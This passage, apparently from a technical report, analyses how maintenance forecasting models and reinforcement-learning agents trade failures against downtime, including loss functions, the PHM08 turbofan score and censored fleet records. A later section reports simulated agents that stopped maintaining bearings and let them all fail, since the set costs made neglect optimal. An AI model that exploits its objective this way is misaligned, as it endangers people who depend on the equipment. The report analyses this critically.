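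The next table applies this to a new part with the Weibull life curve from the previous section, assuming the model has learned this curve perfectly.

| Loss function | Best forecast | Chance that the part fails sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 893 h | 51% |
| Absolute error | 885 h | 50% |
| Pinball, late hour costs 4 times an early one | 607 h | 20% |
| Pinball, 99 times | 216 h | 1% |
| Pinball, 400 times | 136 h | 0.25% |

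A perfect model trained on squared error is therefore late about half of the time. Its developers might still report excellent accuracy.

Pinball loss increases with each hour that a removal is late, but most of the harm from a failure occurs at once. A part that breaks one hour before its planned removal can do as much damage as one that breaks 200 hours before. The 136 hours in the last row differ from the 108 hours in the previous section because that section counted every failure as equal to 400 planned outages, however late the removal was. An operator may find it simpler to choose the percentile directly, as the chance of failure they will accept.

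Estimating low percentiles requires a lot of data. A common benchmark is C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines. Its four main training sets contain between 100 and 260 engines run to failure, according to *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena). In a set of 100, an estimate of the 1st percentile depends on about one engine. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives a general bound in which halving the permitted error quadruples the number of failures a model needs to learn from. The paper analyzes squared error, and forecasting an extreme percentile probably requires more data. Well-run fleets also produce few complete records, because their operators remove most parts before they fail.

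Some researchers make a cautious adjustment after training. Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, subtract a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty:

corrected forecast = μ − p_late·k·σ

Here μ is the original forecast, σ is its standard deviation, p_late is the share of earlier forecasts that were late, and k is a parameter set to 1. If half of the earlier forecasts were late, the correction is half a standard deviation. For normally distributed errors, this moves a forecast from the 50th percentile to about the 31st. Reaching the 1st percentile would take a correction of 2.3 standard deviations.

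Others penalize overestimates of remaining life more heavily but still square the errors. Mountasir and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks, one penalizing overestimates about six times as heavily as underestimates and the other twice as heavily. If errors are normally distributed, the best forecasts under these penalties would be at about the 24th and 39th percentiles of possible remaining life. Even with the sixfold penalty, parts would fail before the forecast about a quarter of the time.

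### The turbofan score

The best-known measure that treats late and early errors differently comes from a 2008 competition of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, known as PHM08. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, described the simulated engines behind it. Let d be the forecast minus the true remaining life, in cycles (flights). Each engine adds a penalty of

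e^(−d/13) − 1 if the forecast is early (d < 0)

e^(d/10) − 1 if it is late (d ≥ 0)

and the lowest total wins. Ramasso and Saxena found this to be the most common performance measure in the 40 studies they reviewed, and *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) still calls it a de facto standard for this benchmark.

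| Size of error | Penalty if late | Penalty if early | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 0.105 | 0.080 | 1.3 |
| 10 cycles | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.5 |
| 30 cycles | 19.1 | 9.05 | 2.1 |
| 50 cycles | 147 | 45.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 cycles | 22,025 | 2,190 | 10 |

For small errors, the penalty for a late prediction is only 1.3 times the penalty for an equally early one. By the pinball formula, a model with narrow uncertainty would minimize its expected penalty by predicting the 10/23 quantile, or about the 43rd percentile, which would make it late about 43% of the time.

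The best forecast becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows, but only slowly. If errors are normally distributed, the best forecast is at about the 38th percentile with a standard deviation of 20 cycles and about the 31st with 40. The standard deviation would have to be about 200 cycles for it to reach the 1st percentile, but researchers commonly cap remaining life in this benchmark at 125 cycles.

 

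Large errors dominate the total. One engine forecast 100 cycles late adds as much to the score as nearly 13,000 engines forecast 10 cycles late. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) notes that the tails of the error distribution strongly affect the score. The formula also ignores how close the engine is to failure. A forecast of 12 cycles for an engine with 2 left adds only 1.72, while a forecast of 130 for an engine with 100 left adds 19.1, even though the first error is more urgent.

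The competition's winners responded to the score by capping their longest forecasts, which reduced the risk of a large late penalty. Ramasso and Saxena report that the organizers changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test partly to check for such caps. They also report that, on the earlier test set, the winner had a false-negative rate of 43.65% and a false-positive rate of 56.35%. These rates add up to 100%, which suggests that they are the shares of late and early forecasts. If so, the winner's share of late forecasts was close to the share that scores best under the formula. This may be a coincidence, since the false-negative rates of the top ten ranged from 28% to 58%.

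Some papers also misprint or misdescribe the formula. Dutta Baruah and Muñoz Organero (2023), in *Explicit Context Integrated Recurrent Neural Network for Sensor Data Applications*, swap the constants, using 10 for early errors and 13 for late ones, while stating that late errors should be penalized more. As printed, the formula penalizes early errors more, and the best forecast under narrow uncertainty moves to about the 57th percentile. They may have computed their results with the usual values. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness* has the usual formula but describes underestimates as late. A quick check is to enter an error of 10 cycles in each direction, which should give 1.72 for the late error and 1.16 for the early one.

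A later competition, PHM 2012, used a stronger asymmetry. According to *SARNet* (2025), the competition's score starts at 1 for a perfect forecast and halves for every 5% that the forecast is late or every 20% that it is early. Near zero error, lateness therefore lowers the score four times as fast as earliness, which corresponds to aiming for the 20th percentile of remaining life. But the score cannot fall below zero, so a forecast that overestimates remaining life by 100% scores hardly worse than one that overestimates it by 40%.

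In many studies, neither kind of asymmetry affects training. *CruiseBench* (2026), for example, a benchmark built on newer NASA engine data, trains its models on squared error and uses the PHM08 score only to report results.

### Prices and limits

If failures have a finite price, an optimizer will accept more of them when the savings are large enough. Suppose a busy season makes each planned outage of the Weibull part ten times as expensive, while the harm from a failure stays the same. The cost ratio falls from 400 to 40. A correctly working optimizer then raises the replacement interval from 108 to about 234 hours, and failures per running hour increase almost fivefold.

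A hard constraint prevents this. In its simplest form, the operator minimizes cost subject to a chance constraint, a limit α on the probability that the part's life L ends before its replacement at age T:

minimize cost(T) subject to P(L < T) ≤ α

With α at 1%, the interval in this example cannot exceed 216 hours, however expensive outages become. If a model underestimates P, the probability of failure, the operator will meet the limit in its calculations but exceed it in service. The limit also has to suit the size of the fleet, since 1,000 parts with a 1% chance of failure each still produce about ten failures per replacement cycle.

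For a series of decisions, the equivalent is a constrained Markov decision process. A program chooses an action in each state of the machine, such as running or inspecting it, and tries to

maximize E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at time t (uptime, for example), cₜ counts failures or other harm, d is the limit, and γ is a discount factor that gives later events less weight. If the program knows the true probabilities of moving between states, a solution keeps expected discounted harm within d. It does not guarantee this for each machine or each run, and a program that is still learning the probabilities may exceed the limit.

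Discounting can itself favor deferring maintenance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per day, a failure a year away counts for about 2.6% as much as one today. If the penalty for a failure equals that of 400 inspections today, it shrinks to about 10 when the failure is a year away. A limit on discounted failures is likewise looser for distant failures.

Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to bad outcomes. One of the most common is conditional value at risk, the average cost Z in the worst 1 − β share of outcomes:

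CVaR_β(Z) = min over v of { v + E[max(Z − v, 0)] / (1 − β) }

If a part has a 0.1% probability of failure and a failure costs as much as 400 inspections, the expected cost of leaving it uninspected is 0.4 inspections. An operator who considers only the average cost would therefore not inspect it. An operator who minimizes CVaR at β = 95%, the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, would inspect it, because those outcomes include all of the failures and cost 8 inspections on average. But minimizing CVaR only gives rare failures more weight, here by a factor of 20, and does not cap their probability. The CVaR estimate also depends on rare events about which there is little data.

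Conformal risk control sets the level of caution from a separate group of cases with known outcomes, called the calibration set. Let λ be a margin that the operator subtracts from every forecast, and let R(λ) be the average loss over n calibration cases. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

(n·R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, even if the prediction model is poor. This requires that a larger margin never increases the loss, and that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, roughly meaning that it comes from the same population.

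Suppose the loss is 1 when the corrected forecast is late and 0 otherwise, and α is 1%. With 100 calibration engines, the formula allows no late forecasts among them, so the margin has to cover the worst lateness in the set. With fewer than 99, no margin satisfies the formula, and the operator has to use a rule that is safe without the model. Lowering α to 0.1% would require at least 999 engines.

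The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so one type of engine could have a much higher risk than another. Exchangeability can also fail because operators change routes and loads, and because the forecasts affect when they remove parts. A calibration set of only failed parts may not represent the fleet either, because it leaves out parts that operators removed before they failed.

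### Pricing a death

Every threshold for inspecting a part implies a weight for a miss relative to a needless inspection, even if no one has calculated it. An operator who leaves a part with a 5% probability of failure in service is treating a miss as less than 19 times as bad as a needless inspection. This is the usual reply to some people's objection that no such weight can be set because no one can say how many inspections a death is worth. The costs do not have to be in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

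Converting a cost ratio to dollars can expose a bad threshold. If a needless inspection costs $1,000, a seemingly strict ratio of 400 puts the cost of a miss at $400,000. If one miss in ten kills someone, that is at most $4 million per death, and less once injuries and damage are counted.

A limit on failure probability also implies a cost for each failure. For the Weibull part with shape 3, a 1% limit gives the same interval as assuming that a failure costs as much as about 51 planned outages. For a part that wears out more gradually, with shape 1.5, the same limit implies about 200. If both failures would cause the same accident, the operator is paying about four times as much to prevent it in the second part as in the first, probably without knowing it.

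The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it does not settle the objection, because an implied price only describes a decision without justifying it. The people who would be hurt may not share in the savings, and they can reasonably ask for a limit on risk that the operator may not trade away. A limit above zero still allows some deaths, so someone has to defend the number chosen.

An operator can both weight failures against outages and set a limit. In the example, counting one failure as equal to 400 outages keeps the interval at 108 hours, well inside the 1% limit. In the busy season, the weighting alone would lengthen the interval to 234 hours, but the limit caps it at 216.

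## What studies on recorded data show

The thresholds and limits in the previous section depend on a probability of failure, which a model has to learn from maintenance records. Those records leave out many of the failures that matter, which often makes deferral look safer than it is.

### Parts that never got the chance to fail

When a workshop replaces a part that still works, the record shows only that the part lasted at least that long. Statisticians call this censoring. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) presents records of an unnamed engine component in Scania trucks. Of the 23,550 trucks in the training set, 21,278 had no repair to the component during the study, so about 90% of the lifetimes are censored.

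Survival analysis is the standard way to use such records. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) applies it to the Scania trucks, using either a failure time or the time observation stopped for each truck. One common method estimates the failure rate at each age by dividing the number of parts that fail at that age by the number still in service. A part removed at 300 hours without failing counts as in service until then and is not counted afterwards.

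This works if the removed parts would have failed at the same rate as the parts left in service. Under condition-based maintenance they probably would not, because mechanics remove the parts that look worst. Under fixed-interval replacement the assumption holds, but no part gets older than the interval.

Good maintenance also makes failures rare. Wang, Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* that machines with preventive replacement may have almost no fault records, although someone still has to decide when to maintain them.

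### A fleet with no failures

Suppose an operator has replaced 200 of the Weibull parts from the previous sections at 108 hours, and none failed before replacement. This is the most likely outcome, with a probability of 78%. The operator now uses a model to estimate the risk of waiting until 554 hours, the interval that maximizes uptime.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of failure before 554 h |
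|---|---|
| Observed failures divided by hours run | 0% |
| Laplace smoothing, constant failure rate | 2.5% |
| 95% upper confidence limit, constant failure rate | 7.4% |
| The true life curve | 16% |

Even the upper confidence limit is less than half of the true risk. It accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that a part is less reliable at 500 hours than at 50. That possibility can't be tested with these records because they include no part older than 108 hours, so they are consistent even with every part failing at 109 hours.

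A larger fleet would help somewhat. With 10,000 parts, the operator could expect about 13 failures before 108 hours, and the ages at which those parts failed would give some indication of wear. But the estimate for 554 hours would still depend heavily on which curve the analyst chose. Lengthening the interval in small steps and measuring the wear on each part removed would be safer. The section on rail investigations describes an overhaul extension in Singapore, where people, not a learned model, made the decision.

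### Warnings with the wrong label

Records can also be wrong about the parts a workshop did examine. If a model warns of a real defect and the mechanic can't find it, the workshop will probably log a false alarm. Suppose a model issues 100 warnings, 60 of them correct, and mechanics find 90% of the real defects. The log will show 54 correct warnings and 46 false alarms, six of which were real defects. A model retrained on this log learns to treat those six defects as harmless.

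Those six are likely the kind that the workshop's methods often miss. If a vibration model had flagged the cool-running freight bearing described in the first section, a mechanic who checked only its temperature would have cleared it. A partial remedy is to track parts after such visits and correct the labels of any that soon fail.

The Scania records can also be wrong in the other direction. Kharazian and colleagues label the component as failed whenever a workshop changed it or marked it as repaired. If a workshop replaces a sound component, the dataset includes a failure that never happened, and a model that predicted it counts as correct.

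### When a model changes its own training data

Suppose 100 of an operator's 1,000 parts vibrate strongly, and 30 of these would fail in the next month. Nine of the other 900 would also fail. A model trained on such data learns that the monthly risk of failure is 30% for parts that vibrate strongly and 1% for the rest.

The operator replaces all 100 strongly vibrating parts, and only nine parts fail that month. If someone then retrains the model and counts the replaced parts as sound, strong vibration appears to carry no risk, and the new model ranks the most dangerous parts as the safest. Under an uptime target, the 100 replacements also look like wasted downtime, which gives the operator a further reason to stop them, and the 30 failures then return.

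If the same month's data were labeled like Scania's, all 100 replacements would count as failures, and the retrained model would put the risk of failure under strong vibration at 100%. Whether retraining makes a model underestimate or overestimate risk can therefore depend on how the workshop codes a replacement.

Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened if nobody had intervened. One of them, inverse probability weighting, gives each part left in service the weight

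w = 1 ÷ (probability that a part with these readings stays in service)

Suppose the workshop was full, so the operator could replace only 90 of the 100 parts, and three of the remaining ten failed. Counting the replaced parts as sound gives a failure risk of 3%. Weighting each of the remaining ten by 10, so that they represent all 100, corrects the estimate to 30 failures in 100.

The method works only if some parts of every kind stayed in service and the records include everything that influenced which parts were replaced. If the mechanics left the ten quietest parts running and nobody recorded that they chose them by noise, the estimate will be too low. If they replaced all 100, no parts remain to weight. An operator can hardly leave suspect parts in an aircraft engine to collect data, but it can measure the damage in the parts it removes or run them further on a test rig, as in the freight-bearing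 study.

Maintenance studies also use causal language for other techniques. Dhande, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance*, built a model around four physical failure mechanisms to identify the likely cause of a predicted failure. *SurvCF(t)* searches for changes in controllable inputs that would lengthen a part's predicted life. Neither technique is meant to infer the failures that earlier replacements prevented.

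### Turbofan forecasts

In the benchmark studies that follow, researchers compare forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody inspects a machine or defers a repair because of a forecast, so the studies can measure forecast errors but not how operators would act on the forecasts.

Three recent studies use the simplest subset of C-MAPSS, NASA's simulation of turbofan engines. This subset has one type of fault and one flight condition, with 100 training engines that run to failure and 100 test engines whose records stop before failure. Because every training engine fails, the training data have none of the censoring found in real fleets.

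Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, trained their model on squared error and used the asymmetric PHM08 score only to evaluate it. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, gave 2.5 times the normal training weight to engines with fewer than 30 flights left, but penalized late and early errors equally. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model*, used the PHM08 formula as the training loss.

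| Study | Where late errors cost more | Root mean squared error | PHM08 score (lower is better) | Engines missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ürgen and Altınel | Score only | 13.28 flights | 320 | 1 of 25 | 2 of 75 |
| Sharma | Nowhere | 16.22 flights | – | 1 of 25 | 3 of 75 |
| Abdullah | Training and score | 17.52 flights | 922 | – | – |

A miss is an engine with at most 30 flights left for which the model predicted more than 30. The two models with a reported miss count were tested on the same 25 engines and missed one each, but 25 engines are too few to establish a low miss rate (see the section on acceptance tests). The count also treats all misses alike. An engine with 29 flights left and a forecast of 31 is a fairly harmless miss, and Ürgen and Altınel describe their errors as borderline cases of this kind.

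The paper calls its model risk-averse, but the model's errors are spread almost evenly around an average of −0.12 flights, so about half of its forecasts are probably late. With both the alarm and the definition of a critical engine set at 20 flights instead of 30, the model missed two of 16 engines. At 40 flights it missed none of 28. The paper suggests a buffer of about five flights around the threshold. Raising the alarm to 35 flights while still defining a critical engine as one with 30 left would make the decision favour early alarms over missed engines, but would cause some extra false alarms.

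Sharma's weighting made forecasts more accurate near failure. Without it, the root mean squared error for engines in their last 30 flights rose from 5.14 to 7.89. The study doesn't report how many engines the unweighted model missed. Across the whole test set, 35% of the forecasts were late, by 16 flights on average and by 50.3 at worst.

Abdullah's result is the most surprising, because a model trained to avoid late forecasts was late by 1.12 flights on average. Abdullah describes most errors as early, which is possible if the late ones were larger. If errors this scattered were normally distributed, forecasts that minimized the PHM08 formula would be about five flights early on average. The model may have been late because it fitted its training engines more closely than the test engines, since minimizing the formula requires little early bias when errors are small.

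The study includes no version trained on a symmetric loss, so it can't isolate the effect of the formula. Its discussion also gives a different score, 1,166.60, and describes it as better than a rival's score of about 980, although lower scores are better. Ürgen and Altınel's much lower score suggests that reducing errors can improve this measure more than using an asymmetric loss, but the two models differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

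Mountasir and colleagues' two networks, described in the previous section, provide a better-controlled test because they differed only in their penalty for overestimates. Both were trained on AI4I 2020, a synthetic dataset of 10,000 observations of industrial machines. The network with the heavier penalty predicted shorter remaining lives, as intended, and was also more accurate, with a mean absolute error of 20.49 against 25.58. However, both networks performed poorly, explaining only 14% and 10% of the variation in remaining life. The researchers did not count misses or false alarms, so the effect on maintenance decisions remains unknown.

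### Misses at 50 times the price

Dhande and colleagues used the same synthetic dataset to compare eight ways of predicting failures. They estimated typical industrial costs at $25,000 for a missed failure, $500 for a false alarm and $5,000 for a planned repair after a correct warning. Each test set had 2,000 machines and 66 failures, and the results are averages over five random splits, with counts rounded.

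| Method | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 66 | 0 | $1,650,000 |
| Logistic regression, failures weighted by rarity | 15 | 333 | $796,600 |
| Same model, threshold tuned to costs | 11 | 502 | $813,000 |
| Decision tree | 6 | 229 | $576,900 |
| Causal model | 6 | 193 | $554,900 |
| AdaBoost | 3 | 275 | $531,500 |
| LightGBM | 6 | 138 | $510,900 |
| Random forest | 2 | 207 | $481,500 |

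The two logistic regressions give the clearest comparison because they differ only in their threshold. Tuning the threshold to the costs reduced missed failures but raised the total cost. A missed failure costs $25,000 and a false alarm $500, a ratio of 50. But a failure caught in time still needs a $5,000 repair, so catching it saves $20,000, the cost of 40 false alarms. The tuned threshold caught about 3.4 more failures per test set but produced 169 more false alarms, or about 50 for each additional failure caught. The threshold was chosen on the training machines and did slightly worse on new ones.

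The first version also weighted failures by rarity, so each one counted about 29 times as much as a sound machine, which was already close to the right ratio. This comparison therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that optimizing for business costs substantially outperforms optimizing for accuracy. The first version achieved about 73% of random forest's savings, and the further gains came with models that can represent non-linear patterns.

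The best model also depends on how much a missed failure costs. At the current thresholds, random forest catches about three more failures than LightGBM but raises 69 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed failure costs more than about 21 false alarms. The researchers, who work for a company called Causify AI, reported plainly that the causal model came fourth on cost.

In *Robust Baselines and Probability Calibration for TPM-Oriented Predictive Maintenance*, Dale Luche, Goussain and de Freitas (2026) changed the training data instead. Again using AI4I 2020, they added artificial failures until failures and sound machines were equally common. With a 50% threshold, the share of real failures their neural network detected rose from 53% to 83%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 80% to 43%. Its probabilities also became less reliable, with the average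 calibration error rising from 0.3 to 4 percentage points.

The researchers had to lower the threshold to 4.4% to find 90% of failures. The network then caught 306 failures, missed 33 and raised 1,196 false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 50% added roughly 30 false alarms for each additional failure caught. That is worthwhile at Dhande and colleagues' prices, but not for an operator who values a caught failure at 20 false alarms.

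### A detector that learns only from healthy machines

Wang and colleagues studied fault detection for a machine with no fault records of its own. They trained a detector on a bearing that had run to failure, then adapted it to a second type of bearing using only data from its normal operation. They also added a training term that penalizes alarms on the healthy data. Adding this term raised the share of alarms that were correct from 91.8% to 99.97%, but lowered the share of faulty moments detected from 74.4% to 71.0%.

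This training increases the penalty for false alarms but has no matching penalty for misses, because the second bearing supplied no faults to miss. The researchers note that without such faults they can't control the miss rate on the new bearing. The same applies to any machine that its operator always repairs early. The operator can use its records to train a model to raise fewer alarms, but can't tell from them when the model raises too few.

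The researchers kept the alarm threshold at 50% and considered costs only when they compared the detectors afterwards. For every 1,000 faulty moments, the new detector missed 290 and raised almost no false alarms, while its closest rival missed 256 and raised 66 false alarms. The new detector is cheaper if a false alarm costs more than about half as much as a miss. For safety-critical equipment, a false alarm typically costs less than that, so the rival is cheaper.

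But at any cost ratio that favors the rival, sounding the alarm constantly would cost less than using either detector. It would miss no faults and raise only about 500 false alarms per 1,000 faulty moments, because about two-thirds of the test moments were faulty. The share was this high because the data came from the last 40 seconds of the bearing's record. In normal service, where faults are rare, constant alarms would cost far more. The ranking at a given cost ratio therefore depends on how common faults are in the test.

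### Real trucks and a manufacturer's prices

Scania's dataset comes closer to practice because it covers real trucks and includes a cost table from the company's experts. It sorts trucks by how many time steps remain before the component fails, but Scania withheld the length of a step.

| Actual state | Predicted: over 48 steps | 24–48 | 12–24 | 6–12 | 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 48 steps left, or no failure | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
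| 24–48 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 12–24 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 6–12 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| 0–6 | 500 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The cost table assigns 7 to 10 units to a needless workshop check. It assigns 500 to sending out a truck that is about to fail, because the truck may break down on the road or disrupt the customer's transport plans. Unlike many benchmarks, the table also includes a cost for underestimating urgency. An alarm one category too late costs 200 units, even though the truck still gets a warning.

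Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, used this table to score three kinds of model. The best model averaged a total cost of 38,811 on the 5,045 test trucks, which they report as an improvement on the entries in a 2024 competition. That model's balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the five categories, was only 25%, compared with 20% for always giving the same answer.

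Only 142 of the test trucks were within 48 steps of failure. Treating every truck as healthy would cost 56,100, and calling in every truck as if it were about to fail would cost 49,671. The best model costs about 22% less than calling in the whole fleet. This saving is useful, but it depends on the prices and the number of failing trucks, and Scania may have altered the published repair frequencies to protect confidential data.

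At Scania's prices, checking all 5,045 trucks would be cheaper than letting 142 break down. A manager judged on uptime would probably still choose to wait for breakdowns, because 4,903 of the workshop visits would be needless.

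## Simulated fleets in which learning agents stop maintaining

In the studies of recorded data, nobody acted on the forecasts. A simulation can test a program's decisions about when to service a machine thousands of times without anyone getting hurt. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, in which the program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the machines, chooses an action, such as servicing a part or leaving it running, and receives a reward, which is negative if the action costs money. The agent is trained to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one.

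Failures are also a sparse signal. An agent that skips a service saves money at once but may take hundreds of other actions before anything breaks, so it struggles to learn which action caused the failure.

### Six bearings and one crew

The clearest case of agents that stopped maintaining comes from Hitachi's industrial AI laboratory in California. In *Planning or Learning*, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026) built a simulation from recordings of six bearings that had run to failure in accelerated tests. The bearings lasted from 86 minutes to almost eight hours, or 515 to 2,803 ten-second steps.

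All six simulated bearings run at once for 8,000 steps, and a single crew can service one per step. A service costs 25 and makes the bearing as good as new. Each running bearing costs 1 per step. A failure adds a one-time penalty, which the researchers varied from 100 to 10,000. The crew can't service a failed bearing, which stays out of use until the end of the run and costs nothing more.

The researchers trained agents with two common methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future cost of each action and picks the action with the lowest estimate, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the probability of each action directly. They compared both with a planner that searches the next 20 steps for the lowest-cost schedule that avoids failure. Avoiding failure is a hard constraint for the planner, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect its schedule.

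| Penalty per failure | DQN: cost (failures) | PPO: cost (failures) | Planner: cost (failures) | Cost of never servicing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 (6.0) | 15,918 (5.2) | 49,176 (0) | 8,134 |
| 500 | 10,534 (6.0) | 32,973 (3.4) | 49,176 (0) | 10,534 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 (6.0) | 25,330 (5.1) | 49,176 (0) | 13,534 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 (6.0) | 47,427 (2.6) | 49,176 (0) | 37,534 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 (5.7) | 54,780 (1.2) | 49,176 (0) | 67,534 |

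The agents' results are averages over three training runs. The researchers inspected the DQN agents and found that almost all had learned to do practically no maintenance. PPO agents did more, but the number of failures did not fall steadily as the penalty rose. The results were similar when a serviced bearing received a randomly drawn new lifetime instead of repeating its recorded one, although PPO agents then had more failures at every penalty.

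### What the objective rewarded

The last column of the table is calculated from the published lifetimes and prices and does not appear in the study. The six lifetimes add up to 7,534 steps, so an operator who never services anything pays 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties. That total equals the reported DQN cost at the four lower penalties.

The planner keeps all six bearings running for 8,000 steps, which alone costs almost 48,000. Its total of 49,176 implies 49 services. By the study's own measure, letting every bearing fail is therefore cheaper than the planner's schedule for any penalty below about 6,940. At penalties up to about 5,200, letting them all fail is the cheapest policy, because even the longest-lived bearing costs more to keep running than to lose. In four of the five cases, the DQN agents had found the best policy under the costs the researchers set.

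The way the researchers chose the final agents also favored doing nothing. They saved each agent every 200 training episodes and kept the version with the lowest evaluation cost, so at penalties up to 5,000 they would have chosen a version that did nothing over a more careful one.

The objective penalizes uptime. *An Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maintenance Decision-Making* (Khorasgani, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same laboratory, instead credited a jet engine with about 1 unit of profit per operating cycle and deducted about 25 for a repair and 250 for a failure. If the 2026 simulation added 1 per step for each running bearing instead of subtracting 1, the planner's schedule would score 46,726. Never servicing anything would score at most 7,534, even with no penalty for failure.

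The result is therefore weak evidence that agents rewarded for availability defer maintenance. Under the do-nothing policy, the bearings ran for only 16% of the available time, so such an agent would have had a strong incentive to service them. The study is better evidence that an optimizer will abandon maintenance if its objective penalizes a running machine more than a stopped one.

### Whether discounting hides the failures

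Lee and colleagues suggest a different cause. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, but even the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515 steps. A penalty of 10,000 that far away counts for only about 57 at the start, so avoiding it seems hardly worth the cost of maintenance. They present this explanation as plausible but unproven, and list other possible causes.

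The explanation has a gap, because an agent can wait until the bearing is nearly worn out instead of deciding 515 steps ahead. One step before failure, discounting reduces the penalty by only 1%, so a penalty of 500 still counts for 495. Servicing the bearing costs 25 plus the future running costs, which discounting limits to about 100 in total. An agent that solved the discounted problem exactly would accept the failure at a penalty of 100 but service the bearing at 500 or more. Discounting strengthens the case for maintenance here, because most of the cost of maintaining a bearing comes from running it for thousands of steps afterwards.

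Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extended the effective horizon to about 1,000 steps, so a penalty 515 steps away kept 60% of its weight. The DQN agents still let all six bearings fail at penalties up to 5,000, and let an average of 5.3 fail at a penalty of 10,000.

The penalty of 10,000 most needs another explanation, because doing nothing there costs about 18,000 more than the planner's schedule. The agents' random exploration may have contributed. A DQN agent acts randomly all the time at the start of training and 5% of the time by the end. With seven actions to choose from, even the 5% rate would service any given bearing about once every 140 steps. At that rate, if an agent never chose to service anything, the shortest-lived bearing would get through its 515 steps without a service only about one time in 40, and the longest-lived one almost never. Random actions would therefore do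 much of the maintenance in training but none in the final evaluation, where the researchers switched them off. The researchers did not test this possibility.

### Bigger penalties and forbidden actions

The researchers tried two ways of making the agents more careful. The first, a form of reward shaping, multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training. The second, action masking, prevented the agents from doing nothing while any working bearing had less than a quarter of its life left. The next table gives the average number of failures among the six bearings.

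| Training | DQN, penalty 5,000 | DQN, penalty 10,000 | PPO, penalty 5,000 | PPO, penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Penalty ten times larger | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Action masking | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Larger penalties had little effect, but the researchers still evaluated the agents at the original prices and apparently used those prices to choose which version to keep. If so, a more careful agent could have emerged in training and been discarded in favor of one that did nothing. The experiment doesn't show that larger penalties fail when developers also use them to select the model.

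Masking prevented more failures, especially with PPO. At a penalty of 5,000, the masked PPO agents had no failures, at a cost about 20% above the planner's. But the mask only required the agent to service some bearing, so an agent could comply by servicing a sound one while the worn one ran to failure. Naming the worn bearing in the rule would prevent this, at least when only one bearing needs the crew at a time.

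The study also includes a simple rule that services a bearing when it has a quarter of its life left. The rule prevented all failures, but its reported cost was 231,336. That implies 7,639 services in 8,000 steps, so the program was probably servicing bearings that didn't need it. One service each time a bearing reached the limit would mean about 65 services and a cost of about 49,600, less than 1% above the planner's cost. The planner took about 90 minutes of computing per simulated run, while the rule took 28 seconds. For an operator who can measure remaining life this well, a simple rule may be enough.

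### Rewards that include output or availability

Other researchers have rewarded agents for keeping machines working. In *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems*, Lamprecht, Wurst and Huber (2021) simulated a production line of five machines. Preventive maintenance took five time steps and a repair after a breakdown took 20, the same 1:4 ratio as in the earlier Weibull example. They rewarded one agent for the number of parts produced, which is close to an uptime target, and based another agent's reward on the costs of maintenance, breakdowns and lost production.

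The second agent did better in both versions of the line, on output as well as on maintenance costs. The first, which was rewarded for output, did reasonably well in one version but poorly in the other, where the machines ran at similar speeds. This doesn't show that output is a bad reward, because the agents also had different discount factors, which the researchers had tuned automatically. The output agent's was 0.870, which gives an effective horizon of about eight decisions, while the other's was 0.993, or about 140 decisions. The output agent may have done worse because it gave too little weight to future output.

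The cost-based reward could have led to the same result as in the Hitachi study, since an agent that never acts incurs no maintenance costs. The researchers avoided this by setting the penalty for idling while a machine was broken at 5, compared with 1.5 for repairing it. They also scaled the production-loss term because an agent might otherwise wait to avoid penalties.

*Smart Commander* (Si, Lu and colleagues, 2026) included availability directly in the reward for a simulated fleet of 12 military aircraft with six repair bays. Separate agents chose missions, assigned aircraft, scheduled repairs and ordered spare parts. The penalty for a failed mission was twice the reward for a successful one.

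| Method | Availability | Successful missions | Successful sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 92.3% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
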